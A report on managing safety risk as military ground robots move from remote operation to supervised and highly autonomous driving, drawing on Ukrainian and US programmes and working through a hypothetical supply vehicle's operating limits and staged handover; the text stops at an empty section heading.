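# Managing risk in the move from remotely operated to highly autonomous military ground vehicles

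## Military ground robots today and the basic terms of risk

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no person on board. Either a remote human operator or the vehicle's own software may drive it. Armies once used UGVs mainly for bomb disposal. They now also use them to haul ammunition and water to front-line positions, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines, and carry machine guns. Most UGVs still have a human driver, who controls them by radio or cable. But armed forces, including those of the United States and Ukraine, are buying or testing vehicles that drive themselves, and some of these vehicles also search for targets.

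Letting software drive a vehicle changes which accidents can happen and who can stop them. An armed force that does this has to find the new dangers, reduce them, and decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

### What ground robots do

Robots for bomb disposal and mine clearing matured during the American campaigns after 2001. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a survey of US military ground autonomy published by Harvard's Belfer Center, describes them as remote-controlled machines with perhaps a limited ability to navigate alone. Army engineers are now considering harder jobs for robots. In August 2026, US soldiers at Fort Bragg tested unmanned systems for breaching, or opening a path through an enemy's obstacles (Oliverio, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026).

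Ground robots in Ukraine are used mainly for transport. Small Russian attack drones have made a wide belt near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, as Farrell explained in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Supplies leave a rear depot by truck, then move to a pickup, then to an all-terrain vehicle or a motorcycle, and finally to a soldier's back. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, places the robots in the last part of that chain, between the furthest point a normal vehicle can reach at tolerable risk and the positions beyond it. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons in the same month a year later. About 95 percent of its robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat.

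Ground robots also carry casualties back from the front. In March 2026 a robot called Bizon drove about 12 km to a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk and 12 km back, on a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The trip took 12 hours. A drone hit the robot on the way and the crew briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier lived. In another case Bidochko describes, Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him out.

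Fighting is a small part of what military ground robots do, and the record of armed robots is mixed so far. Late in 2025, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it (Atlantic Council, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Someone still had to service and reload it every 48 hours. A year later, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without infantry, and Russian drones defeated the attack (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026).

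### How a person drives one from a distance

The driver watches video from the robot's cameras and steers with a hand controller. For each correction, the camera takes a picture, the robot sends it, the driver sees it and moves the stick, the command travels back, and the motors respond. Ukrainian ground robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, or just over 4 metres per second, according to Bidochko. If the control sequence takes half a second (an assumed figure, for illustration), a robot at that speed travels about 2 metres before the correction takes effect. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, identifies this delay and enemy jamming as the two faults that push Ukrainian units to spend scarce money on better links.

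Every type of control link has weaknesses. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt a radio signal. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. Ukrainian crews also use the Starlink satellite service and relays carried by aircraft, and switch between links as conditions change. Since mid-2026, Russia has fielded jammers built to flood the frequencies that Starlink terminals use. Distance is also a problem, because many early robots had a planned control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km. When the video fails, the robot may end up in a crater or stopped on an exposed road.

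Each additional remotely operated vehicle generally needs another operator, and a single mission can demand hours of unbroken attention. Remote operation keeps operators out of danger but does not free them for other work. This demand for labour, together with jamming, is the main practical argument for letting software drive.

Some parts of operating ground robots are already automatic. Most systems labelled "autonomous" in Ukraine follow a preset route or steer round simple obstacles, and leave important decisions to an operator. Other software marks likely enemy positions on the driver's screen or helps to aim a gun. The US Army has worked for years on leader-follower convoys, in which a person drives the first truck and driverless trucks follow. Developers in Ukraine are now concentrating on navigation without satellite positioning, hazard detection, and software that lets a robot carry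 on or return when it loses contact.

### Remote, supervised and highly autonomous

Luber and Navas complain that many sources mix up unmanned and autonomous vehicles. They define an autonomous ground vehicle as one that can perform "some or all aspects" of its operation without direct human input. This separates autonomous vehicles from those that are merely unmanned, but "some or all" still puts a robot that holds its own speed in the same class as one that crosses a forest alone. The important distinction for risk is whether a person can step in before harm occurs, and three terms classify vehicles on that basis.

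In *remote operation*, a person drives the vehicle continuously from elsewhere, using cameras and a data link. In *supervised autonomy*, the vehicle performs a task itself while a person watches and can intervene in time. A *highly autonomous* vehicle performs a task for long periods without a person watching or able to intervene in time.

These terms describe individual tasks, and one vehicle performs many. In an invented example, an unarmed, tracked supply vehicle with a top speed of 15 km/h carries half a tonne from a depot to infantry positions 12 km away. Its unit might run the trip as follows.

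| Part of the trip | Who does the driving | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km of mapped track behind the lines | Software drives and nobody watches the video | Highly autonomous |
| 3 km of farm road through a village | Software drives while a soldier watches, ready to brake | Supervised autonomy |
| The last 1 km and the unloading point | A soldier steers throughout | Remote operation |

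A vehicle can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks at the same time. An armed scout vehicle may drive itself to a hilltop, then wait for a person to operate its sensor or weapon. Luber and Navas expect most armed scout vehicles to combine autonomy and human control in this way. A useful description of a vehicle as autonomous therefore has to specify the task.

The second definition depends heavily on the words "in time". Suppose the supply vehicle is travelling at full speed when a villager steps out 10 metres ahead. The vehicle will cover that distance in 2.4 seconds. Within that time the picture has to reach the supervisor, the supervisor has to notice and react, the brake command has to travel back, and the vehicle and its half-tonne of cargo have to stop. A soldier watching one screen might manage it. If the same soldier is watching four, noticing alone could use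 up the 2.4 seconds, and then the vehicle is highly autonomous for the task of avoiding people, regardless of how the unit classifies it.

The line between supervised and unsupervised autonomy can be fine, as a recent Ukrainian drive shows. A National Guard company scanned a route with a laser, built a three-dimensional map from the scan, and let a robot follow the route for almost 20 km with nobody steering. This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones, as Mukhina reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026). The drive counts as supervised autonomy if the crew could have stopped the robot in time if something had gone wrong, but they may not have been able to while watching for other threats.

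### Ukraine's scale of use

Ukrainian ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Ukrainian Defence Ministry figures cited by Farrell. The number rose steadily in between, with 11,028 supply and evacuation missions in April, 16,664 in June and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The number of units using ground robots nearly doubled, from 117 in January to 230 in May.

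These figures show how much the robots are used, but they are a very poor measure of safety. Crews log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. The count leaves out failed missions, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Losses are clearly heavy. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a manufacturer, said one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day. Most of the causes Bidochko lists are enemy threats, such as mines, drones and gunfire, but the list also includes communication failures and bad terrain.

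Griessel (2026) wrote in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026. Griessel also thought that a lack of standardisation among manufacturers makes the robots hard to operate at scale. Bidochko disagrees, crediting common standards with letting more than 200 manufacturers supply what increasingly works as one fleet. The disagreement matters for safety because evidence about one model's brakes or cameras is of little use in judging a different model's.

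Nearly all of these missions still appear to be driven remotely, though neither mission count separates those driven by a person from those driven by software. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), an April commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes the vehicles as "mostly still remotely operated", with autonomy confined to specific tasks. The head of Ark Robotics, a company in the field, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous, but this is one executive's guess and covers all combat technology, including aircraft. Even the attacks that made headlines as robot assaults depended on drivers. Ukraine used dozens of ground and air drones in its attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, and *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the ground vehicles still needed human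 operators.

### American programmes

The United States has far fewer ground robots in combat than Ukraine and has invested more in self-driving. Many of its vehicles are also more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, as Croxton pointed out in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (2026).

Three Army programmes illustrate the range of current military ground robots. The Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET) carries loads for a nine-soldier infantry squad. The Army wanted it to carry 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) for 60 miles in under 72 hours, chose a General Dynamics vehicle in 2018, and picked companies for a second phase in 2024. Soldiers originally drove the S-MET with a tethered hand remote. Overland AI, a company that makes driving software, has since fitted one with its own software and hardware for a breaching experiment, according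 to Defense and Munitions' *Overland AI*. The same chassis has therefore been both remotely operated and self-driving, and a soldier standing in front of it would not notice the change.

The second programme adds self-driving kits to heavy supply trucks the Army already owns. It began with 41 trucks, and by July 2025 two companies, Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, were building prototypes. The third programme, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, was the most ambitious. It was meant to produce a family of robotic scouts and escorts for crewed fighting vehicles, ideally with one operator controlling several vehicles. The Army chose Textron's Ripsaw 3 as the winner in March 2025, but paused the programme in May, judging it too expensive and too focused on hardware.

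Buying continued after that pause. In June 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) reported a first-of-its-kind production contract for the Marine Corps. The Army is also testing commercial self-driving cars and vans on two bases, in Georgia and Texas. In the Georgia pilot, human drivers spend the first weeks mapping approved routes before the software takes over (Nieberg, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, 2026). Those routes are a simple example of operating limits, which are the terrain, weather, speed, people nearby and mission for which an autonomous function is approved.

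### The DARPA trial at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, sent four self-driving vehicles to look for an enemy on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* described the vehicles in its headline as detecting, tracking and engaging simulated threats. The vehicles came out of RACER, a four-year DARPA programme to develop software for driving off-road, at speed and without GPS, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

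The test can be reconstructed from two fuller accounts, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) and, from Taiwan, *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026). An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. Three vehicles waited while the lead vehicle climbed a hill. Halfway up, it identified a possible target by itself, stopped, and waited for instructions. The operator could use its small drone to inspect the target or deliver an explosive. Two other vehicles then moved up in support, and a person triggered a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

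The hill, the driving and the detection were real, but the enemy and the rocket were not, although one photo caption calls the event a live-fire exercise. People chose where to send the vehicles, judged what the sensors had found, and decided whether to attack. In the terms above, the vehicles drove and searched under supervised autonomy, and the weapon stayed under human control. The word "engaged" in the headline therefore wrongly implies that the machines decided to attack. Jason Gregory of DARPA said the core principle of the test was that the robots do all the moving and detecting but do not fire until a human gives the order. This division is why armed vehicles need further approvals of their own.

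商傳媒 gives no figures for missed targets, false alarms or human takeovers, so the trial shows that the vehicles can perform the task but not how often they would fail. DARPA planned more tests for December to get feedback from soldiers who use the system.

### The pressure to move quickly

On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth US combatant command, as Peniston reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Combatant commands direct forces from several services for one region or function. This one would have some of the powers of a separate service and is meant to speed up the adoption of unmanned systems across all the services.

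A one-page memo of 30 November gives the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command a tight timetable, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By 4 December the team was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. By 31 December it is to confer with Congress about the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment, and by 7 January 2027 it is to nominate a commander. The command should reach initial operational capability, meaning it can begin work in basic form, by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

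None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or safety. The omission doesn't mean much, because the memo is about setting up a headquarters, which can set safety rules later. Still, the people who do the safety work will be working under deadlines meant to ensure speed. Ukraine has a different and much stronger reason to move quickly, because a slower robot programme leaves more soldiers on foot and exposed to drones. Some have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave a position.

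### Hazard, mishap, risk and residual risk

Four terms recur in all work of this kind, and people use them loosely in everyday speech. The invented supply vehicle can illustrate each one.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. For example, mud on the front camera is a hazard if it stops the software from detecting a person on the track. It is a hazard even before it causes any harm, and most trips with a muddy camera will end without harm.

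A *mishap* is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage, such as a vehicle with a muddy camera running over a soldier's leg. If a Russian drone destroys the vehicle, that is a combat loss, because somebody intended the damage. A software error can still contribute to a combat loss, for example by halting the vehicle in the open, where a drone finds and destroys it.

*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose engineers estimate that a vehicle will seriously injure someone once in every 10,000 trips. A unit that makes 100 trips a month would average one serious injury about every eight years, while a fleet that makes as many trips as Ukraine's did in October 2026 would average about three a month. The risk per trip is the same in both cases, so anyone who quotes a probability has to specify its unit, such as per trip or per month.

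*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. The engineers add a washer for the camera and a bumper that cuts the motors on contact, and they limit the speed to 5 km/h near people. They now estimate the residual risk at one serious injury in 100,000 trips, which an official will have to accept or refuse. At Ukraine's October tempo, that would still mean a serious injury about every three months. All of these numbers are invented, and justifying them is the hard part for a real vehicle.

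### The driver as a safeguard

A muddy camera is hardly a hazard while a soldier is driving remotely, because the soldier sees the picture go brown, stops, and asks somebody to wipe the lens. No engineer had to design that response or write it down as a requirement. A remote driver also notices that the video has frozen, that a bridge on the map is no longer there, or that a patch of road looks freshly dug and may hide a mine. The driver understands that a man waving both arms wants the vehicle to stop, and can phone the depot to ask whether an odd order is a mistake. An armed force that removes the driver loses everything the driver did, including tasks nobody ever listed. For each task, it can build a substitute, restrict the vehicle to places where the task will not be needed, or accept the added risk.

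Human drivers bring hazards of their own, so remote operation should not be treated as a safe baseline. Drivers see only a narrow, delayed picture of the vehicle's surroundings. They also tire, and a trip like the one near Pokrovsk lasts 12 hours. When the link drops, as it often does in Ukraine, they cannot intervene. At that moment, a vehicle with software that can stop it or turn it back would be safer than a remotely operated vehicle without it. Whether greater autonomy reduces the overall risk depends on the vehicle, the place and the task.

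## Setting the steps and the operating limits

Handing the driving to software starts with writing down the many things a remote driver does that nobody has recorded. An official can sensibly approve a specific step, such as letting a vehicle steer itself along one mapped track, at night, below a stated speed, but not "more autonomy" in general. The official can then withdraw approval if the vehicle does anything outside those limits.

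### The supply run in three steps

The hypothetical supply vehicle weighs two tonnes, including its half-tonne load. Its unit plans to automate its 12 km trip from the depot towards the forward position in three steps. In step 1, a soldier drives it remotely the whole way. In step 2, software drives it between waypoints (map points it must pass in order) while a soldier watches and can stop it. In step 3, it makes the same trip at night without supervision.

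For steps 2 and 3, the unit has replaced the farm road through the village with a field track that passes 200 metres from the nearest house. In every step, a soldier still drives the vehicle remotely for the last kilometre, because the ground around the forward position is full of people, wire and fresh craters that no map shows.

The US Army wants vehicles for much the same work. In August 2026 it chose six companies to build prototypes that resupply infantry at the front line and bring back casualties (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). It also chose five companies for Project SUSTAINMENT, which covers medium-sized vehicles for high-risk supply routes (Molinelli, 2026, *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*).

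### Who performs each function

The unit's plan for the first 11 km lists each function and assigns it to somebody or something at each step.

| Function | Step 1: remote driving | Step 2: supervised waypoint driving | Step 3: unsupervised night runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and hold speed | Soldier | Software | Software |
| Stop for obstacles | Soldier | Soldier, with a stop button | Software |
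| Avoid people | Soldier | Soldier, with a stop button | Software |
| Choose the route | Soldier, while driving | Soldier, before departure | Soldier, before departure |
| Recover from a lost link | Software stops the vehicle | Software stops the vehicle | Software continues along the route |
| Report position and faults | Soldier, from the video | Software, and the soldier checks | Software, whenever it has a link |
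| Use a weapon | No weapon fitted | No weapon fitted | No weapon fitted |

Even the remotely driven vehicle has one autonomous function, its response to a lost link, because no soldier can tell it what to do after the link drops. A soldier still chooses the route, even in step 3. The weapon row is included for an unarmed vehicle so that nobody can add a machine gun and treat it as just another load.

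In step 2 the software also runs its own detector for people and obstacles, but the plan does not rely on it. Writing "soldier and software" in those cells would be dangerous, because weaknesses in either could be excused by pointing to the other. A test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software did not predict her path correctly or slow the car. The design relied on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, use the case to show that people often get too little time to react when an automated system needs them to step in.

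### Why one autonomy level is not enough

A vehicle's functions carry very different risks. Makers and buyers often describe the whole vehicle with a single level of autonomy, which is convenient but hides those differences. On the car industry's numbered scale, for example, a Level 4 car does all the driving within its approved conditions.

Suppose two vehicles are both labelled "supervised". One stops for people by itself but needs a soldier to tell it which fork to take. The other chooses its own route but relies on the soldier to notice people. If the soldier looks away for ten seconds, the first vehicle may take a wrong turn. The second travels about 42 metres at full speed and will not stop for a villager in its path.

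A single autonomy level also describes the human's job poorly. Thieme and colleagues warn that a higher level can leave a person with fewer tasks, but the remaining tasks may demand much more attention and matter more for safety. One example is watching a vehicle that almost never needs help.

A label such as "remotely controlled" also does not help anyone predict what will go wrong with a vehicle. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* reports that Russia's Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat robot with some automatic functions such as following preset paths, had trouble in Syria with movement, communication, firing and its operator's awareness of the surroundings. Each of these problems calls for a different fix.

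### Writing the operating limits

Operating limits, or the operational design domain, define where and when each allocation holds. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, which sets out a method for assuring autonomous systems, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out that a robot in a retirement home may need different safeguards from a physically identical one in a factory. Their method asks engineers to argue that their description of the operating domain covers everything in the surroundings that could affect safety. That standard is demanding for a factory and much harder to meet near a front line.

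Operating limits often exclude particular places. Nieberg reports that, for the self-driving pilot program at Fort Benning, the Army has ruled out routes near the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. The unit writes these limits for the supply vehicle's night runs.

| Condition | Limit for the night runs | How the unit or vehicle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | The mapped 11 km only, and only if a soldier has driven it remotely in the past 48 hours | Position compared with the map |
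| Speed | 15 km/h, or 5 km/h on the stretch nearest the village | Sensors on the tracks |
| Visibility | Sensors can pick out a person at 13 metres | Marker posts at known distances |
| People nearby | Village curfew in force and no soldiers due on the track | Call to headquarters before departure |
| Communications | Link may fail anywhere before the last kilometre | Signal check at the handover point |
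| Enemy interference | No reported mines or ambush on the route, and no more than 1 km without reliable positioning | Patrol reports, and satellite position compared with distance travelled |

Each limit needs the check in the right-hand column, because a limit has no effect if nobody can check it. Software can measure whether the sensors detect a post at 13 metres, but not whether there is "good visibility". Detecting the post is still little evidence that the sensors would detect a person lying in a ditch. The check on people is the weakest in the table because it relies on a phone call made before the vehicle leaves.

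The 13 metres comes from the distance the vehicle needs to stop. If it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a steady rate *a*, it stops after

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

The operating limits should cover speed and visibility in one rule, because the safe speed depends on how far away the vehicle can reliably detect a person. For example, if the software takes half a second to detect a person and apply the brakes, and the loaded vehicle then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 6.4 metres to stop from 15 km/h (4.2 metres per second). The engineers double this distance to allow for mud, slopes and late detection. If dust cuts the reliable detection range to 4 metres, the same rule leaves 2 metres for stopping, and the highest safe speed is about 7 km/h.

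The operating limits also depend on the choice of sensors. *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian staff-college paper, compares two ways for a driverless truck to follow a leader. One uses GPS points recorded by the lead truck, along with radar and laser sensors. It cannot track the leader's path without GPS, and its sensors give off signals that an enemy can detect. The other uses a camera, which needs no GPS and gives off no extra signals, but dust or smoke can hide the leader, and vibration on rough ground can blur the video enough to send the truck off course. An army could reasonably buy either, but it would need to set separate operating limits for each.

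### Leaving the limits

McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its intended conditions. Their method therefore requires a plan for entering and leaving those conditions safely, and for staying safe outside them when handing control to a human would be impracticable or unethical. In step 3, a handover is impracticable for most of the route because nobody is watching the vehicle and there may be no link to it.

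Thieme and colleagues conclude that stopping is not always the safest way for a vehicle to fail. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. That September, another stopped on tram tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. The researchers suggest that the cars in the June incident might have done better to find a parking space first. Those cars were also within their approved operating conditions at the time, so staying within the limits does not guarantee good behaviour.

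A drone can make it much more dangerous for a supply vehicle to stop in the open. The unit therefore picks waiting points along the track, under trees or behind walls, about a kilometre apart. If visibility falls, the vehicle slows until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. If that is not enough, or if the vehicle breaches another limit, it drives slowly to the nearest waiting point it can reach safely, switches off its motors and reports when it can. This is its *safe state*, the condition a vehicle should enter when something fails. If it cannot detect people at all, it stops where it is, because the unit would rather lose the vehicle than have it hit someone.

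That choice is reasonable when the vehicle carries ammunition and water, but it would be a very bad one with a wounded soldier on board. The limits for the night runs therefore cover cargo only, and using the same vehicle for evacuation would require a new decision about when to stop.

### When an enemy causes the breach

Unlike rain, an enemy may want a vehicle to stop and can learn what makes it do so. Smoke can blind a camera, jamming can remove satellite positioning, and a log across the track may be enough to hold a vehicle in front of a waiting drone. If the vehicle responds to each of these in the same way every time, the enemy can easily choose where it halts.

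Past frequency is a poor guide to how often a military vehicle will leave its limits. Dust might have stopped the supply vehicle on one run in 50 all summer. Once the enemy notices this, they might use smoke to stop it every night. For each limit, the engineers should ask how easily somebody could force the vehicle outside it and what that person would gain.

The operating limits have to allow for some interference. Jamming is routine at the front, so a vehicle that had to stop whenever it lost its link would be useless for the night runs. The plan therefore lets the link fail anywhere in the first 11 km, and the software must be able to follow the track without it. Perry notes that friendly jamming equipment can also disrupt the link by accident.

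A crew in an ambush may have good reason to drive through an obstacle instead of stopping, but doing the same in civilian traffic could kill people. Perry argues that military software would have to learn to tell the two situations apart. Under the supply vehicle's plan, the software doesn't need to do this because the vehicle is never allowed to push through anything. This means accepting that the enemy will sometimes stop it.

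### From a safety driver to obstacle avoidance

Developers need other ways to keep people safe while the software matures. *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)...*, Fratrik's talk on applying the US military's system safety standard to autonomous ground vehicles, sets out the usual order of safeguards. Developers begin with a safety driver on board, then use an emergency stop and keep people away, then rely on the vehicle to detect obstacles and stop, and finally to steer round them.

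A safety driver can take over when the software makes a mistake. At Fort Benning, each vehicle will be tested with a safety driver on board before any fully driverless operation. The supply vehicle has no seat, so in its earliest trials a soldier walks alongside with a stop button, which also keeps the speed down.

Before the emergency stop can brake the vehicle, the observer has to notice the problem and press the button, and the signal has to reach the brakes. If this takes two seconds and the braking is the same as before, the vehicle travels 12.7 metres before it stops at 15 km/h, but only 3.3 metres at 5 km/h. The villager in the earlier example stepped out 10 metres ahead, so the stop would come too late at full speed. The unit therefore limits step 2 to 5 km/h wherever people might reach the track.

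Fratrik also showed a video of a crewed tank driving onto a trailer, reportedly with its throttle stuck, and asked what would stop a runaway tank with nobody in it. A stop button would not work if it depended on the same faulty throttle control.

Obstacle detection moves the job of watching for obstacles from the observer to the software. It can be quite crude and still protect people, as long as it stops the vehicle for anything solid in the way, but the vehicle will also halt for tall grass. Obstacle avoidance lets the vehicle steer round an object and continue, but the software must determine what the object is, whether it will move, and whether the ground beside it is safe. A mistake can take the vehicle off a cleared track and on to a mine. In step 3, the supply vehicle may therefore steer round an object only if it stays within the width of the mapped track.

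Fratrik describes programmes whose safety arrangements change from phase to phase and sometimes differ between events held at the same time. Components also differ in maturity. Sensors and motors often come off the shelf, while the software that interprets the scene and plans a path tends to come from research. Fratrik advises asking what the project relies on for safety today, and whether that differs from what the vehicle needs for its mission. If obstacle detection replaces a safety driver, the engineers also have to re-assess every hazard for which they had relied on that driver.

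### Closed zones borrowed from mining

Mines already run huge driverless trucks by keeping people away from them. ISO 17757, an international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, describes an *autonomous operating zone*, an area set aside for such machines to reduce risk through isolation. Fratrik's example is a Komatsu haul truck with no cab. It runs largely by itself, and workers use a wired control to move it manually.

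A mine can do this because one company controls the gates, the roads and nearly everyone inside. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about London's driverless Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the trains. An army can use many of the same controls at a depot or on a training range. Fratrik suggests a battlefield version, in which friendly troops stay out of an area so that autonomous vehicles can operate freely there.

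Keeping people off the supply track becomes unreliable near the front. A commander can order soldiers to stay off it but has no authority over the enemy, and villagers may never hear the order. Even friendly troops will not always comply. A soldier walking back from a lost position at night may have no working radio, and may take the track because it is the only route without mines. An empty track used by one kind of vehicle is also easy for the enemy to watch and mine. Fratrik notes that military developers face pressure to use new technology with little separation in time or space between vehicles and people.

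The unit treats the field track as a closed zone during curfew but does not assume that it is empty. The closure makes encounters with people less likely, but the detector still has to work when one happens.

### RAND's convoy study

The US Army faced the same choice with its supply convoys about when to remove the human driver. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed it to look for self-driving trucks. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) announced a study of three ways to use them.

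| Concept | Who rides in the trucks | Fewer soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crewed lead truck, and one soldier in each following truck | 28 per cent |
| Partially unmanned | A crewed lead truck, and nobody in the following trucks | 37 per cent |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody in any truck | 78 per cent |

The percentages are relative to the Army's practice at the time, which put two soldiers in each cab. They count soldiers exposed to danger, not expected deaths, and they depend on which other vehicles are in the convoy. Every fourth or fifth truck may carry a gun, and the convoy will usually include ambulances, recovery vehicles and fuel tankers, according to GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*.

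If taking one of the two soldiers out of every following truck removes 28 per cent of the convoy's soldiers, those trucks must have carried about 56 per cent of them. Taking out both should then remove about 56 per cent, but RAND's figure is 37 per cent. If the estimates describe the same convoy, about a third of the soldiers who leave the cabs must be riding in other vehicles. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes such an arrangement, in which the freed soldiers crew protection vehicles or rest.

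RAND nevertheless recommended the option with the smallest reduction, as an interim step towards trucks with nobody inside. Its main worry was that a truck would stop at an obstacle it could not handle. The trucks behind it might then have to stop too, making the whole convoy an easy target. A soldier in the cab can take the wheel at once. Without one, as Perry explains from the study, a driver has to leave an accompanying armoured vehicle and walk to the stuck truck, possibly under fire.

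The recommendation also rested on the judgement of McKay, the study's lead author, that the trucks were ready for roads and cities if a soldier stayed on board to cover their weaknesses. A demonstration suggested that trail driving was within reach. The study's summary gave 2019 as the earliest date for unmanned followers on highways, but by the announcement in February 2020, RAND expected that they were still several years away.

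A serious argument against the bridge was that it kept a soldier in every lightly protected cab for the whole trip, whereas the partially unmanned version could move people into armour. The count of soldiers at risk does not reflect this difference in protection. The bridge also depended on one person staying alert in a truck that mostly drove itself, and McKay identified the design of warnings and displays as its main technical weakness. In the bridge's favour, *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* cites a RAND estimate that it would raise soldier productivity by 38 per cent. RAND's argument seems stronger for a convoy likely to meet obstacles under fire, because a stopped truck endangers everybody around it.

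### What became of the convoys

The US Army began its leader-follower truck programme in 2017. It planned for two soldiers in a lead truck to bring four unmanned trucks behind them, and nine by the 2030s. In 2020 it sent soldiers 60 sets of equipment to test. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reports that the Army shut the programme down in 2023 and began turning the trucks back into ordinary ones. The contractor Robotic Research received $53.1 million for the final work on the programme.

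The Army then turned to commercial companies for the self-driving truck kits, under the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S) programme. That December it paid three companies a total of $14.8 million for four prototypes each (Higgins, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, 2023). In early 2025 a general expected the finished system to raise the sustained throughput of transport companies by 50 per cent, but this figure did not come from a test (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*, 2025).

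According to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, Carnegie Robotics has since won the competition over Forterra, and the Army aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027. In June 2026, Army Contracting Command (2026) asked the company to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract. The trucks are to have three modes: moving in a convoy, being driven remotely by a soldier, and following waypoints on a planned route. The human has a different job in each mode, so approval of one mode should not carry over to the others.

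### Entry and exit conditions for the supply vehicle

The unit now writes down what must be true before each step begins, what would justify moving on, and what would end the step early. The trip counts, which are invented, are large enough to show whether the procedure works but far too small to show that serious injuries are rare.

| Step | Before it starts | Before moving on | What ends it early |
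|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote driving | Trained driver; vehicle stops by itself when the link drops | 60 trips, 20 of them at night; full map of the track; log of everything the driver had to deal with | Vehicle keeps moving after losing the link |
| 2. Supervised waypoint driving | Stop button works along the whole 11 km; one soldier watches one vehicle | 100 trips, 50 of them at night; software detects every test dummy at the required distance; lost-link behaviour works on a closed track | Soldier cannot stop the vehicle in time, or loses the video without the vehicle stopping |
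| 3. Unsupervised night runs | All operating limits met that night; an official has accepted the residual risk | No further step planned | Dawn, the end of curfew, a missed person, or a stop that nobody can explain |

Before starting step 2, the unit adds each problem the driver solved in the step 1 log to the list of functions, because the software will have to handle the same situations. For example, the driver may have waited for a farmer to move a cow, or backed away from freshly dug earth. The log is easy to neglect because a trip in which the driver solved every problem looks like a success.

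In step 2, the soldier must press the button as soon as a person seems to be in danger, without waiting to see whether the software will react. The engineers then use the recording to work out what the software had detected. An early press is not a failure by the soldier, but the trip does not count towards the 100 until the engineers have explained the press.

Returning to an earlier step is deliberately easier than advancing to the next one. Any soldier who sees the vehicle fail to detect a person can suspend the night runs immediately, but only the official who approved the runs can restart them.

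## Finding the hazards that appear as the human role shrinks

Each time software takes over part of the driving, some hazards disappear, others stay, and a few appear that no remote driver had to handle. The unit therefore searches for hazards again before each step of its plan. The operating limits keep the search manageable, because the engineers only have to consider the ground, weather and people the limits allow, and what happens when the vehicle goes outside them.

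### Two quick methods

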